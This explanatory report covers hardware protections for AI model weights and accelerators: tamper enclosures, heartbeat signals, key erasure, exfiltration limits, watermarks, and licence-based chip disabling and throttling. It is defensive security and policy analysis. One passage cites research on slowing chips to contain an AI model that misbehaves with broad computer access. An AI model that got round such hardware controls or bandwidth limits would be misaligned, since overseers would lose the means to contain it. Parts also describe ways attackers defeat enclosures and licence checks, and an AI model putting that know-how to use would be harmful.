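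Hardware certified at level 3 can be quite different from hardware certified at level 4. The Amazon module with the tamper switch is certified at level 3, while IBM's 4767, certified at level 4, has a mesh all around it plus voltage and temperature sensors. As of April 2025, only four devices on sale had the level 4 rating, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They came from IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines, whose ENFORCER SRX1 is the closest of the four to an AI server because it protects a whole server blade. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a partner's product page, calls it the first level 4 server ready for cloud use.

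A certificate means that a particular version of a module met the requirements when a laboratory tested it. It does not show how much money or time an attack would take. In *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a survey written at IBM, Weingart argues that physical protection, like other competitive technologies, needs constant review and improvement.

The physical rating also does not cover every program the module runs. The IBM 4758 was the first device to reach level 4 under an earlier version of the standard. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, from the University of Cambridge, describes the device as shielded, set in resin, wrapped in a protective membrane, and fitted with temperature and X-ray sensors. In 2001, Cambridge researchers nevertheless extracted a key without opening the casing, by exploiting weaknesses in the financial software that IBM supplied with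 the module.

IBM doubted that the attack would be feasible in a realistic installation, where other safeguards would surround the module, but it recommended turning off one of the software's functions. According to the University of Cambridge page, both sides agreed that the hardware's certification was unaffected. The case is still a warning for AI servers, because even a perfect enclosure won't protect the weights if an attacker can make the software inside send them out through the network port.

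As far as outsiders can tell, the best security modules have resisted physical attacks well. In 2021, Staat and colleagues knew of no public case of a successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art module. But other researchers used needles to get past the tamper sensors in two simpler devices, both card-payment terminals, and read card details and PINs.

This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because manufacturers keep their designs secret and few independent researchers get to attack the modules. An intelligence service that had broken one would also have good reason to keep quiet. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

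### Enclosures for AI hardware

The most detailed public plan for enclosing accelerators is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, from Petrie and colleagues. A secure enclosure would contain an accelerator, its memory and the secure processor mentioned earlier. This processor, called the guarantee processor, checks what the accelerator is doing. Several accelerators could also share an enclosure and a guarantee processor. If the sensors detected tampering, they would erase the secrets on the accelerator and the guarantee processor, including the key that signs statements about the accelerator's use. The owner could also choose a version that destroys the accelerator when it detects tampering.

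The tamper circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor and have no outside connection, so that a hacker or hostile government could not trigger it remotely to attack thousands of chips at once. Someone with physical access could still set it off.

Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare and the extra cost to be small. They roughly guess that a cost increase of 1% to 2% would ordinarily be acceptable, or 5% if regulation required it. For the $550,000 Nvidia server mentioned earlier, the ordinary range would be $5,500 to $11,000. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. That date now looks unrealistic for integrated hardware, which would have taken until the end of 2028 even by their shortest estimate. An early version would therefore have to fit around existing chips.

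Some small organisations are trying to build enclosures of this kind. TamperSec, a start-up, says its product will prevent nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, and has recruited engineers to develop sensor layers, networks of conductive traces and shielding. According to its recruitment notice, the work includes testing under electrical interference and thermal stress, but the notice gives no results. Another team, listed in the PL Network directory, says it has demonstrated prototypes of open, tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and other events, though demonstrating a prototype is much easier than building one that withstands an attack.

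Independent attacks would provide better evidence. In 2026 Lucid Computing was recruiting a security lead for a test site for attacking systems that verify AI hardware, according to a job notice from Effective Altruism. The job includes overseeing the installation of verification devices on a working GPU cluster and planning for well-resourced adversaries, including the building's operators. The company intends to publish its threat models and inspection methods. For an accelerator enclosure, useful results would include how many devices the attackers broke before succeeding, how long the successful attack took, and how often the sensors gave false alarms.

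### The heartbeat

An alarm sent only when a sensor detects an intruder is unreliable, because the intruder can cut the network cable first. A regular heartbeat signal avoids this problem, because cutting the cable stops the signal and its absence serves as a warning. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any accelerator that misses one.

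A useful heartbeat would contain the device's identity, the state of its sensors, a hash of its firmware and something to prove that the message is new. The device signs all of this together:

*s* = Sign(private key, identity ‖ sensor state ‖ firmware hash ‖ freshness value)

The symbol ‖ means the device joins the items into one message. The sensors should also be able to erase the private key when they detect tampering, so that an opened device can't produce a valid heartbeat, whatever software it runs. Otherwise, an intruder who took control of the device's software could keep signing "all OK" with the lid off.

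The freshness value can be a counter. This stops simple replay and needs no incoming messages, so it suits an isolated data centre with a one-way link to the outside. But an owner who could make the device send its heartbeats early might store a month of them, open the enclosure, and release them on schedule. A nonce from the verifier prevents this but requires a two-way connection, which an isolated site could provide by putting the verifier's computer inside the building.

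As with any signed reply, the verifier also has to time the heartbeat to rule out a relay.

How often the device should report depends on what an intruder could do between two heartbeats. Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes, so staff might be able to cut the connection in time if the heartbeat comes every minute, but the thief would probably have finished if it comes every hour. For a smuggled chip, a daily heartbeat would usually be enough, since moving the chip takes days and the new owner wants to use it for years.

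Frequent heartbeats also mean more accidental gaps. Suppose 100,000 chips report every minute and the network loses 1% of the messages at random. If the verifier raised an alarm after three consecutive misses from the same chip, it would get about 140 false alarms a day. Waiting for five would reduce that to roughly one every ten weeks, but would delay detection by two minutes. Real losses come in clusters, because a failed switch can disconnect a whole row of racks, so the verifier should also check whether neighbouring machines have stopped reporting.

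After several missed heartbeats, the verifier could send a new challenge by another network route. If that failed, it could stop sending the device new keys or model weights and alert someone to inspect the machine. None of these steps would damage anything if the cause were just a loose cable.

A device that resumes contact after a silence should not be trusted automatically. Staat and colleagues argue that even a temporary loss of power to the sensors must count as a loss of integrity, because an intruder could have altered them in the meantime. A backup battery can keep the sensors running through an ordinary power cut, and the next heartbeat can then confirm that they never stopped. If they did stop, the device should stay locked until someone has inspected it. According to Thales' *Tamper Protection*, a SafeNet Luna security module already stays locked after a tamper event until the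 appropriate authority clears the event or someone resets the module. If an accelerator's owner is under suspicion, that authority would have to be someone else, and the owner should not be able to unlock the device by resetting it.

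## Erasing the keys to stored model weights

When a sensor detects an intruder, the server has to make its model weights unreadable before the intruder can copy them. The usual method is zeroisation, the erasure of cryptographic keys and other secrets. Erasing a key protects only encrypted weights, and a server running a model usually holds an unencrypted copy as well.

### From the drive to the accelerator

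Suppose a server with Nvidia's confidential-computing mode switched on loads a model from a drive. The weights go through up to five stages.

1. On the drive, the weights are in encrypted form. The key may be inside the drive or, if the server's software does the encryption, in the server's memory. Gu and colleagues describe software encryption as the general practice, using a standard Linux tool called LUKS.
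2. The server's main processor decrypts the file inside a confidential virtual machine, which is isolated from the server's operator. The processor encrypts everything this virtual machine keeps in main memory, with a temporary key that stays inside the processor.
3. Nvidia's driver encrypts the weights again to send them to the accelerator. The driver and the accelerator agreed on this key at startup, so each has a copy.
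4. The accelerator decrypts the weights and puts them in its own memory. On an H100, according to Gu and colleagues, they have to be in plaintext (unencrypted) there while the chip works on them, so there is no key to erase. The chip instead blocks other devices from reading that part of its memory.
5. If the model is spread over several accelerators, they exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs.

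Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that without confidential computing the weights are also in plaintext in main memory and on the links. They found that turning it on reduced speed by about 1% to 3% when running well-configured models on B200s, and by 10% to 13% when training on eight of them. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a reduction of 4% to 8% when running models on H100s.

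The virtual machine also needs the model's decryption key, which Nvidia describes sending only after the machine has passed attestation. A key server that accepted a forged attestation like those in the TEE.fail research could send the key to a machine with no protection.

Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a standard for protecting weights without relying on the main processor. The weights would stay encrypted from their origin until they were inside the accelerator, which would keep its keys in a secure component that the rest of the server could not read. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor to isolate their memory.

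### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

| Accelerator | NVLink traffic | Accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Probably plaintext, but accounts differ |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | No NVLink | Encrypted |
| Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | "Protected", with no clear statement on encryption |

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, write that weights stay encrypted in a B200's memory, but their list of encrypted boundaries includes only the connection to the main processor, the command channel and NVLink. They measured speed and did not test security. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models using confidential computing, lists main memory, the connection to the processor and NVLink as encrypted, and treats the GPU's cores and memory separately.

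In their Nvidia white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys used to encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could refer either to stored data or to data moving in and out. In their step-by-step description, the GPU decrypts data when it arrives and then processes it, with no mention of encrypting it again for storage.

Nvidia is much clearer about the RTX PRO 6000, stating in the release notes that the GPU encrypts its traffic with external memory. The difference is probably due to where the memory is located. The RTX card's memory chips are on the circuit board, where someone could attach a probe to the connections. The B200's memory is inside the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach it, an attack that Nvidia's threat model excludes.

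For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Nvidia promises in *Confidential AI Solutions* to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states" across a rack of 72 GPUs. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus. Neither statement establishes that data stored in memory is encrypted, because a bus only carries data between components, and "protect" could mean blocking access to memory. Until Nvidia is more specific, anyone designing a tamper response for a B200 or Rubin system should assume that the weights in accelerator memory are in plaintext.

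### Why a tamper response erases the key

A drive that writes 5 gigabytes a second needs 200 seconds to overwrite the trillion-weight, 1-terabyte model described earlier. If an intruder pulled the drive out after ten seconds, 95% of the model would still be there. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, so a circuit can erase it almost at once.

Overwriting can also miss data. Flash drives contain more storage than the user can access, and they keep moving data to spread the wear. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the US government's guidance on erasing data, gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of storage, of which the user can access only 900 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). Old data may remain in the other 124 gigabytes.

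Physical destruction has problems too. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts that a laboratory can still read. They also advise against shredding or pulverising drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because even a small piece of a modern drive can hold a lot of data.

Cryptographic erasure destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data where it is. Chandramouli and Hibbard say this takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive. Guessing a well-chosen 256-bit key would take about 10⁵¹ years on a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second. But a thief who has the drive can still read the weights if they obtain another copy of the key.

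### Self-encrypting drives and hardware security modules

A self-encrypting drive has a built-in circuit that encrypts everything the server stores on it, and the user can't turn this off. The data key, which encrypts the contents, stays inside the drive. A wrapping key usually encrypts the data key, and the server has to supply the wrapping key or a password to unlock the drive. Destroying the data key or every copy of the wrapping key makes the contents unreadable.

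If the owner has never set a password or key, a stolen drive that constantly encrypts its data will still decrypt it for any computer it is plugged into.

A hardware security module can store the wrapping keys for many servers and release each key only to a server that passes the module's checks. Erasing the module's keys doesn't affect a server that has already received its own. Each server therefore needs its own sensors and a small key store that the sensors can clear. The server should also alert the module, so that an intruder can't get the key again by restarting the server.

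In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise relying on cryptographic erasure only if the owner encrypted all the data before storing it, knows where the keys are, and can erase every copy of them. Turning encryption on later is not enough, because unencrypted data may remain in parts of the drive that the user can't reach. Federal agencies must also use encryption modules validated under FIPS 140.

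Chandramouli and Hibbard published the final version that September. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the revision expands the types of key that an owner can erase for this purpose, refers to an international standard for zeroisation, and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. The guidance is mainly for owners who are disposing of or reusing equipment and have time to check the result. An AI server under attack would have to erase its keys automatically, perhaps while losing power.

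### What happens when a sensor fires

A complete response for a server that is running a model could go as follows.

1. The sensor signals a dedicated circuit, which acts without waiting for the operating system.
2. The circuit clears the key store. Many security modules keep their keys in memory that needs constant power from a battery, so cutting the power helps to erase them.
3. The main processor and the accelerators discard their temporary keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's system destroys these when the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets. What remains in main memory is then unreadable.
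4. The accelerators overwrite their own memory, and the circuit then cuts their power.
5. The drives also lose power and lock. They still contain the encrypted weights, but the server no longer has the key.

Step 4 has to erase the data itself, since plaintext memory has no key to erase. Accelerator memory is much faster than a drive. VentureBeat reports memory speeds of about 8 terabytes a second for each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 system. The server tray described earlier has 1.15 terabytes of accelerator memory, or about 288 gigabytes per GPU, so its four GPUs, at full speed, could overwrite it in about 36 milliseconds.

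The overwriting has to finish even if the intruder cuts the power first. At roughly 5,000 watts for the four GPUs, 36 milliseconds of overwriting takes about 180 joules, which a bank of capacitors inside the enclosure could supply. The GPUs would also need firmware that starts overwriting on an emergency signal. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Nvidia's software cleaning up the GPU before a virtual machine closes, but that cleanup is part of an orderly shutdown.

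Cutting the power without overwriting the memory is simpler but less certain to erase the data, because memory chips lose their contents gradually, over seconds or longer, and more slowly when cold. Leftover data in main memory matters less because it is encrypted, provided that the processor has lost the key. If accelerators also encrypted their memory, erasing one more key would replace all of step 4.

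The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues lists zeroisation as one possible response to tampering but sets no time limit for it. A useful limit would depend on how quickly an intruder could get from the enclosure's outer wall to the memory or its connections.

### Leftover keys

Erasing a key doesn't protect the weights if another copy of the key survives. This is a particular concern with software encryption tools, which typically store keys in files or other places that software can reach, according to Chandramouli and Hibbard. A key may also survive in a crash report or on another server that runs the same model. Giving each drive its own key limits the damage, since a key left on one server then can't unlock a drive stolen from another.

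Owners also keep backup keys so that they don't lose the model to a false alarm or a broken server. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against trusting cryptographic erasure on a device with backed-up keys unless the owner is very confident about how those keys are stored. A lab with a second copy of the weights in another building may not need to back up a drive's key, because it can reload the model from that copy if the key is lost.

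If a backup of the key is necessary, the owner can split it between several people. For example, three people can each hold a share, so that any two shares reconstruct the key but one alone reveals nothing. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this kind of split for sensitive operations on weights. After a theft, the owner should destroy the backup of the stolen drive's key, because the thief may be waiting to obtain it.

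An attacker may be able to learn a key without opening the enclosure. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes attacks that infer keys from a device's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and says current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them. An enclosure that detects drills and needles would not detect an antenna picking up emissions from outside. The main defences are shielding and circuits designed to give off the same signals whatever the key is.

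### Unlocked drives

A self-encrypting drive normally locks when it loses power. If a thief keeps the drive powered while moving it to another computer, it may stay unlocked. Stealing a whole running server on a portable power supply could also keep its drives unlocked.

As a precaution, a server can keep its drives locked whenever possible. Once the model is in accelerator memory, the server may not need the drives again until it restarts, so it could lock them and erase its copy of the key. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers of about 10 gigabytes a second to each B200. At that rate, four B200s could load a 1-terabyte model in about 25 seconds if the drives kept up. Locking the drives works less well for training, because the server regularly saves new versions of the weights.

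### Weights that leave over the network

The most serious gap is that a thief may not need to touch the hardware. Someone who controls a server's software can have it read the weights and send them out without triggering any tamper sensor. Erasing the key afterwards doesn't affect the thief's copy, though it destroys the owner's. IAPS lists three ways out of a data centre: the main network, the separate network technicians use to manage machines, and covert channels.

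Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware-enforced bandwidth cap that would slow such a theft. At 1 megabit a second, copying out a 1-terabyte model would take about three months. A thief could cut that to about six weeks by first compressing each weight from eight bits to four, with some loss of quality. The same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of the model's answers every second, at four bytes each.

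Limiting the rate of outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. It suits a lab that uses its best model internally for research, which is the main case they have in mind. A company that serves millions of customers sends out far too much text for such a limit. The draft proposes ways to reduce the output, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and processing results inside the enclave, but leaves the actual speed limits open.

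### Marks and beacons in weight files

If the weights do get out, a hidden mark can help the owner prove where they came from. One method uses a secret table of numbers *xᵢⱼ*. For weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, bit *i* of the mark is

*bᵢ* = 1 if Σⱼ *xᵢⱼwⱼ* > 0, and 0 otherwise

The owner trains the model slightly further until these bits match a chosen message. An unrelated model would match a 64-bit message by chance about once in 18 billion billion tries. But the owner has to register the secret table before the leak, because it is easy to invent a table afterwards that produces a chosen message from any model.

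To check such a mark, the owner needs the leaked file. If the thief only offers the model as an online service, the owner can instead ask it secret questions that the owner trained it to answer in unusual ways. Putting a different mark in each data centre's copy could also show which site leaked the file. Someone with two copies could compare them to find where the marks differ, and further training might weaken a mark.

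Chrapek and colleagues point out that such methods mostly detect theft after it happens, often need expensive retraining, and can change the model's accuracy. Some other schemes make a model work badly without a secret input. A thief who broke into a running server would probably find that input too, because the server needs it to use the model.

A beacon that reports a stolen file's location is much less promising. Weights are only numbers, and what happens to them depends on the program that loads them. Some file formats can include code that runs when someone opens the file, so a beacon could catch a careless thief, but a careful one would extract the numbers with their own software on a computer with no internet connection. For the same reason, the owner can't disable a stolen copy, since the thief's software doesn't have to receive or carry out commands.

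Beacons are more useful before the file leaves the owner's internal network. The owner can place a decoy weight file there and raise an alarm if anyone opens it, since no legitimate job would.

### Current recommendations for protecting weights

The strictest proposals aim for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. This level means protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and adding new security features to chips.

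The draft would put all hardware that can access the weights in continuous, windowless enclosures, with interlocking double doors at every entrance. Racks that process the most sensitive models would need shielding that reduces the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Any cable carrying an enclave's traffic out of the secure area would run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic was encrypted.

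Guards would have to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes where sensitive material is accessible outside locked containers, and within 15 minutes where it is locked away. Either response time is too slow to replace automatic key erasure, because a terabyte takes 80 seconds to copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection.

The draft also bans wireless devices from these areas. Unless the standard made an exception, this would rule out Bluetooth tags, 5G location checks and probably the radio-based tamper sensors described earlier. Sites with the most valuable weights would then have to rely on wired sensors, meshes and inspections.

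RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that only run finished models. They would be divided into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. The protocols for passing data between the parts would be checked with mathematical proofs. RAND recommends these centres for national security and emergency response, and believes operators could build them now with proven technology.

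The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which RAND accepts would make it unsuitable for many uses. A finished model is also easier to protect than one in training, where researchers keep changing the code and the weights.

Ordinary data-centre standards require much less than these proposals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that they rarely call for enough protection against electromagnetic leaks, except at classified sites. NIST's draft analysis of threats and security gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, published in July 2026, makes only basic recommendations.

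## Disabling an accelerator: self-destruction and expiring licences

Erasing the keys on a stolen server protects the model weights on its drives, but the accelerators still work, so a smuggler who only wants the chips loses nothing. Making a diverted accelerator worthless requires a mechanism that stops it from computing.

An authority could send the chip a command to switch off. A circuit inside the enclosure could disable the chip when sensors detect tampering. Or the chip could contain a dead-man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

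### Why an "off" command fails

A remote command works only if it reaches the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* points out that there is no reliable way to send one to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. A smuggler can easily arrange all three conditions. A metal room blocks radio signals, and a cluster can train or run a model offline once the data is on site. If the buyer wants internet access, a firewall can discard any message that might carry the command. An "off" command is therefore most effective against mostly honest owners who have not tried to avoid it.

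There is little experience with disabling accelerators. Sharma wrote in *'Kill switch'* in November 2026 that there was no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled chips over an export-control violation. Nvidia rejects built-in kill switches and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

Under the clause that the CAIS Action Fund quotes, nobody may read the Chip Security Act as requiring kill switches. A manufacturer could still choose to add one, although the Fund says the Act forbids them.

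### Permission that runs out

With a dead-man's switch, the chip stops working unless its owner obtains a new licence before the old one expires. A regulator can therefore disable a chip it has lost track of by not renewing the licence, without having to reach the chip. Shielding or disconnecting the chip no longer helps the smuggler, because that keeps out new licences too.

The American think tank CNAS (2024) outlined a hardened security module that would block a data-centre AI chip if its operating licence or firmware was out of date. In the flexHEG design from Petrie and colleagues, the processor guarding the accelerator could block it after, say, three months without a firmware update. The parties controlling the rules could change that interval.

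*The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)* notes that a chip can check a licence offline, and that owners can renew licences when they have a connection or by physical delivery. For example, a courier could bring them to an isolated data centre on a disk.

The regulator still has to know which chips to refuse. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 1,000 accelerators, secretly sells them to a buyer in China, and keeps applying for licences. If the regulator approves the applications, the company can email the licences to the buyer and the smuggled chips will run normally. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) suggests random inspections. The regulator could then refuse licences for any missing chips. The regulator could also require a timed location check before each renewal.

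A licence scheme can stop a chip from working but can't find out where it is, so it complements location checks, which can reveal that a chip may have been smuggled but can't disable it.

### Destroying a chip that someone has opened

Someone with enough skill and equipment might be able to remove or bypass a dead-man's switch. A local tamper response is meant to disable the accelerator before they succeed. It has no effect on a smuggled chip that nobody opens, so it is mainly useful for protecting the licence check.

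*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes three ways to damage the chip permanently:

- **Antifuses** are tiny components that start out disconnected and become permanently connected when a high voltage passes through them. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them across the chip and make it work only if they are in a particular pattern. The tamper circuit would connect many more, which would ruin the pattern. Because the antifuses are part of the silicon, nobody can add them to a finished chip.
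- **A capacitor** stores charge while the machine is running. When the sensors detect tampering, it releases a surge of voltage that damages critical parts of the accelerator. This needs only fairly simple additional circuits and no change to the main chip, so it is a good candidate for retrofitting.
- **A heat-producing layer** on the chip's surface would destroy it with a burst of intense local heat. This is the most experimental option. The layer would have to withstand the accelerator's normal heat for years without going off.

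*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes destructive tests on a GPU, which had mixed results across setups.

The capacitor gradually loses its charge when the power is off, such as during transit. A thief who stole a crate of servers from a warehouse could wait for the capacitor to drain, unless a battery kept it charged and the sensors powered.

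The enclosure could also disable the chip without damaging it. If the enclosure generates its own key, as described earlier, the manufacturer can use that key to encrypt firmware that the accelerator needs. The chip then can't load its firmware once someone has damaged the enclosure. But chips of the same model probably need much the same firmware, so an attacker with one unencrypted copy could revive every disabled chip of that model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak such a copy.

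### How Petrie's security blocks work

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also by James Petrie, gives the most detailed public design for a dead-man's switch. In this design, each of the thousands of security blocks on a chip checks its own licences.

1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
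3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The signed nonce is the licence.
4. The block uses the authoriser's public key, which is part of its wiring, to check that the signature is genuine and matches its current nonce.
5. If the check succeeds, the block raises its usage allowance by a set amount.
6. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one.
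7. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls until another valid licence arrives.

The nonce prevents replay, because an old licence contains the wrong number. The block stores only a public key, so it has no secret for an attacker to extract. This is an advantage over the location checks described earlier, which depend on a private key inside the chip.

The allowance goes back to zero whenever the chip loses power. A thief who unplugs a server loses whatever allowance was left, and the chips won't run again without new licences. But honest owners also need new licences after every restart. The block doesn't need a trustworthy clock because it counts operations, not days.

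### Checking the numbers

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

The paper's estimate of the replay risk is inconsistent. It assumes that the authoriser has issued about 36 trillion licences, based on a million chips running for five years with two licences per block per day. That total requires 10,000 blocks per chip, but the paper's footnote uses 1,000, which gives only 3.65 trillion. The mistake makes no practical difference, because the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵ with the larger total and 1 in 10²⁶ with the smaller.

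The number of blocks matters much more for how much data leaves the site. The paper's figure of about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip is also consistent with roughly 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the nonces would total 160 kilobytes per chip. In the earlier example of an isolated site with 100,000 chips, a compromised design that hid stolen data in the nonces could then leak a one-terabyte model in about a month instead of 500 days.

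The authoriser would also have to produce about 230,000 signatures a second for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, if every block were renewed twice a day. That is possible with enough equipment, but it would be a large service to run securely.

### Why an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks

Each block controls something small but essential, such as an addition or whether a packet of data goes left or right. If a block locks, the calculations that depend on it fail. An attacker who bypassed half the blocks would still have a chip that produced wrong results.

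*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims to make an attacker bypass every block on a chip, whereas normally an attacker needs to succeed only once and a defender has to stop every attack. If an attacker could bypass each block without damaging the logic beside it 99.9% of the time, they would get through all 10,000 blocks on only about one chip in 22,000. At ten minutes per attempt, one chip would also take about ten weeks of continuous work.

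The attacker may not need to bypass every block. Accelerators contain many identical processing units, and manufacturers routinely sell chips with a few units switched off because of defects. If the 10,000 blocks were spread evenly over 132 units, each unit would have about 76. With the same 99.9% success rate on each block, the attacker would fully unlock about 93% of the units and could leave the rest idle. Many of the blocks therefore need to be on paths that every unit depends on, such as the connections to memory. The paper recommends checking the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control every path.

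A success rate of 99.9% is a high estimate for an attacker. The paper notes that the circuits on advanced chips are finer than the most common editing tools can resolve. It also proposes placing the security transistors right next to the logic they control, so that a slightly misplaced edit would break the chip. Attacks that disturb the voltage to make a circuit skip a check are usually unreliable even against a single circuit. The blocks could also run their checks at random times so that one disturbance would not affect them all.

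These calculations also assume that the blocks fail independently. An attacker who found a design flaw shared by all the blocks, or stole a signing key, could unlock every block on every chip. The paper therefore proposes mixing several types of block, some with different signature methods in case quantum computers break the usual ones.

One type uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. The nonce specifies 50 of those bits, which a valid licence must contain. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret. The paper estimates that guessing a licence would then take about a year. That seems optimistic if the attacker can keep requesting new nonces until an easy one comes up, so the block would also need a limit on failed attempts.

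Ansari considers it a weakness that no single protective boundary surrounds the spread-out blocks. FlexHEG's single guarantee processor is easier to shield, but an attacker who gets through the shield has only that processor to defeat. A chip could use both, with an enclosure around the whole accelerator and security blocks inside it.

### Licences in firmware

Petrie's earlier proposal needs no new hardware. The manufacturer would add a licence check to the accelerator's firmware, the low-level code that runs when the chip starts. The regulator signs each licence, a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

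When the chip starts, it looks for a licence that has a valid signature, names that chip and has a higher number than any licence it has already used. It records the number, adds the licence's allowance to a meter and begins work. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The chip has to store the last licence number, or the owner could use the same licence forever. Ordinary flash memory isn't safe enough, because an attacker could restore an earlier copy. Signing the record would not help, because the old record would also have a valid signature. Petrie suggests one-time fuses, which can count up but not down, but the chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, or longer if the chip restarted often, because a restart discards the remaining allowance. If a regulator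 stopped issuing licences, a diverted chip might therefore keep running for weeks.

An owner could also stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue new licences only after the chip provides a signed statement that it has used its old ones.

| | Firmware licensing | Embedded security blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed | Security features already on some chips | Thousands of new circuits on each chip |
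| Defence against replay | A record of the last licence used | A new random nonce for each licence |
| Data the owner sends out | The chip's identity number | A nonce from every block at each renewal |
| What an attacker must defeat | One licence check | Most of the blocks |
| Chips already sold | Covered if the owner installs the update | Not covered |

An attacker has far fewer points to defeat in the firmware version. They might install an older version without the licence check, tamper with the meter, or disturb the chip's voltage while it is checking the firmware's signature. Chips can block older versions by storing the lowest version number they will accept, and they can compare several meters for consistency. But if the manufacturer signs a version with a serious flaw, an attacker can run it indefinitely on any chip that still accepts it. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021, when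 it accidentally released a driver that removed its limit on cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards.

One successful method of attack could also work on thousands of chips. Petrie accepts that the firmware version is vulnerable to physical attacks, but argues that these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on that scale. Those obstacles are a reasonable defence against a reseller, but a weak one against a state that can afford a laboratory.

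The main advantage is that an update could reach chips already in use. Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. This would work for companies that want to stay on good terms with Nvidia and the regulator. The update would not reach the smuggled chips already in China, because their owners would have no reason to install it.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

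An expired licence could slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU would fall to 1% of its normal performance, so 1,000 smuggled accelerators would do the work of ten. An honest owner whose licence was late could still run diagnostics.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for ways to slow a chip by degrees. They simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted different parts of its memory system, including the L2 cache, which stores recently used data for all the processing units. They measured how this affected the two stages of running a language model, reading the prompt and then generating the answer piece by piece.

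Making the cache eight times slower to respond cut the speed of generating answers by 80% but barely affected reading prompts. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size cut the speed of reading prompts by up to 80% and had almost no effect on generation. A throttle would need to combine these restrictions to slow both stages, since either one alone would leave one stage running at nearly full speed.

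Performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. The extra circuits would be small because they resemble ones chip designers already use.

Ma and Forzani are mainly concerned with an AI model that misbehaves while it has broad access to a computer. They assume that nobody can alter the circuits on the chip, so their results don't show how well a throttle would resist a smuggler with a laboratory. They also don't specify what would trigger the throttle. A smuggler could block a remote command, like any other "off" command, but using the expiry of a licence as the trigger would avoid that problem.

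Cutting a chip's performance by 80% would also deter smugglers less than RAND's 99% cut, since 1,000 slowed chips would still do the work of 200 at full speed. A partial slowdown might be a sensible first step when a regulator is unsure whether a chip has been diverted.

### What exists and how long the rest would take

Several of the parts needed for expiring licences already exist. According to Petrie, Nvidia's documentation indicates that the H100 checks its firmware's signature and blocks older versions, but the documentation doesn't include how much secure memory is left for recording licences. Intel sells Intel On Demand, which uses a similar principle to unlock features of a chip, as Ansari notes. Engineers have also built compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers, the main components of a security block.

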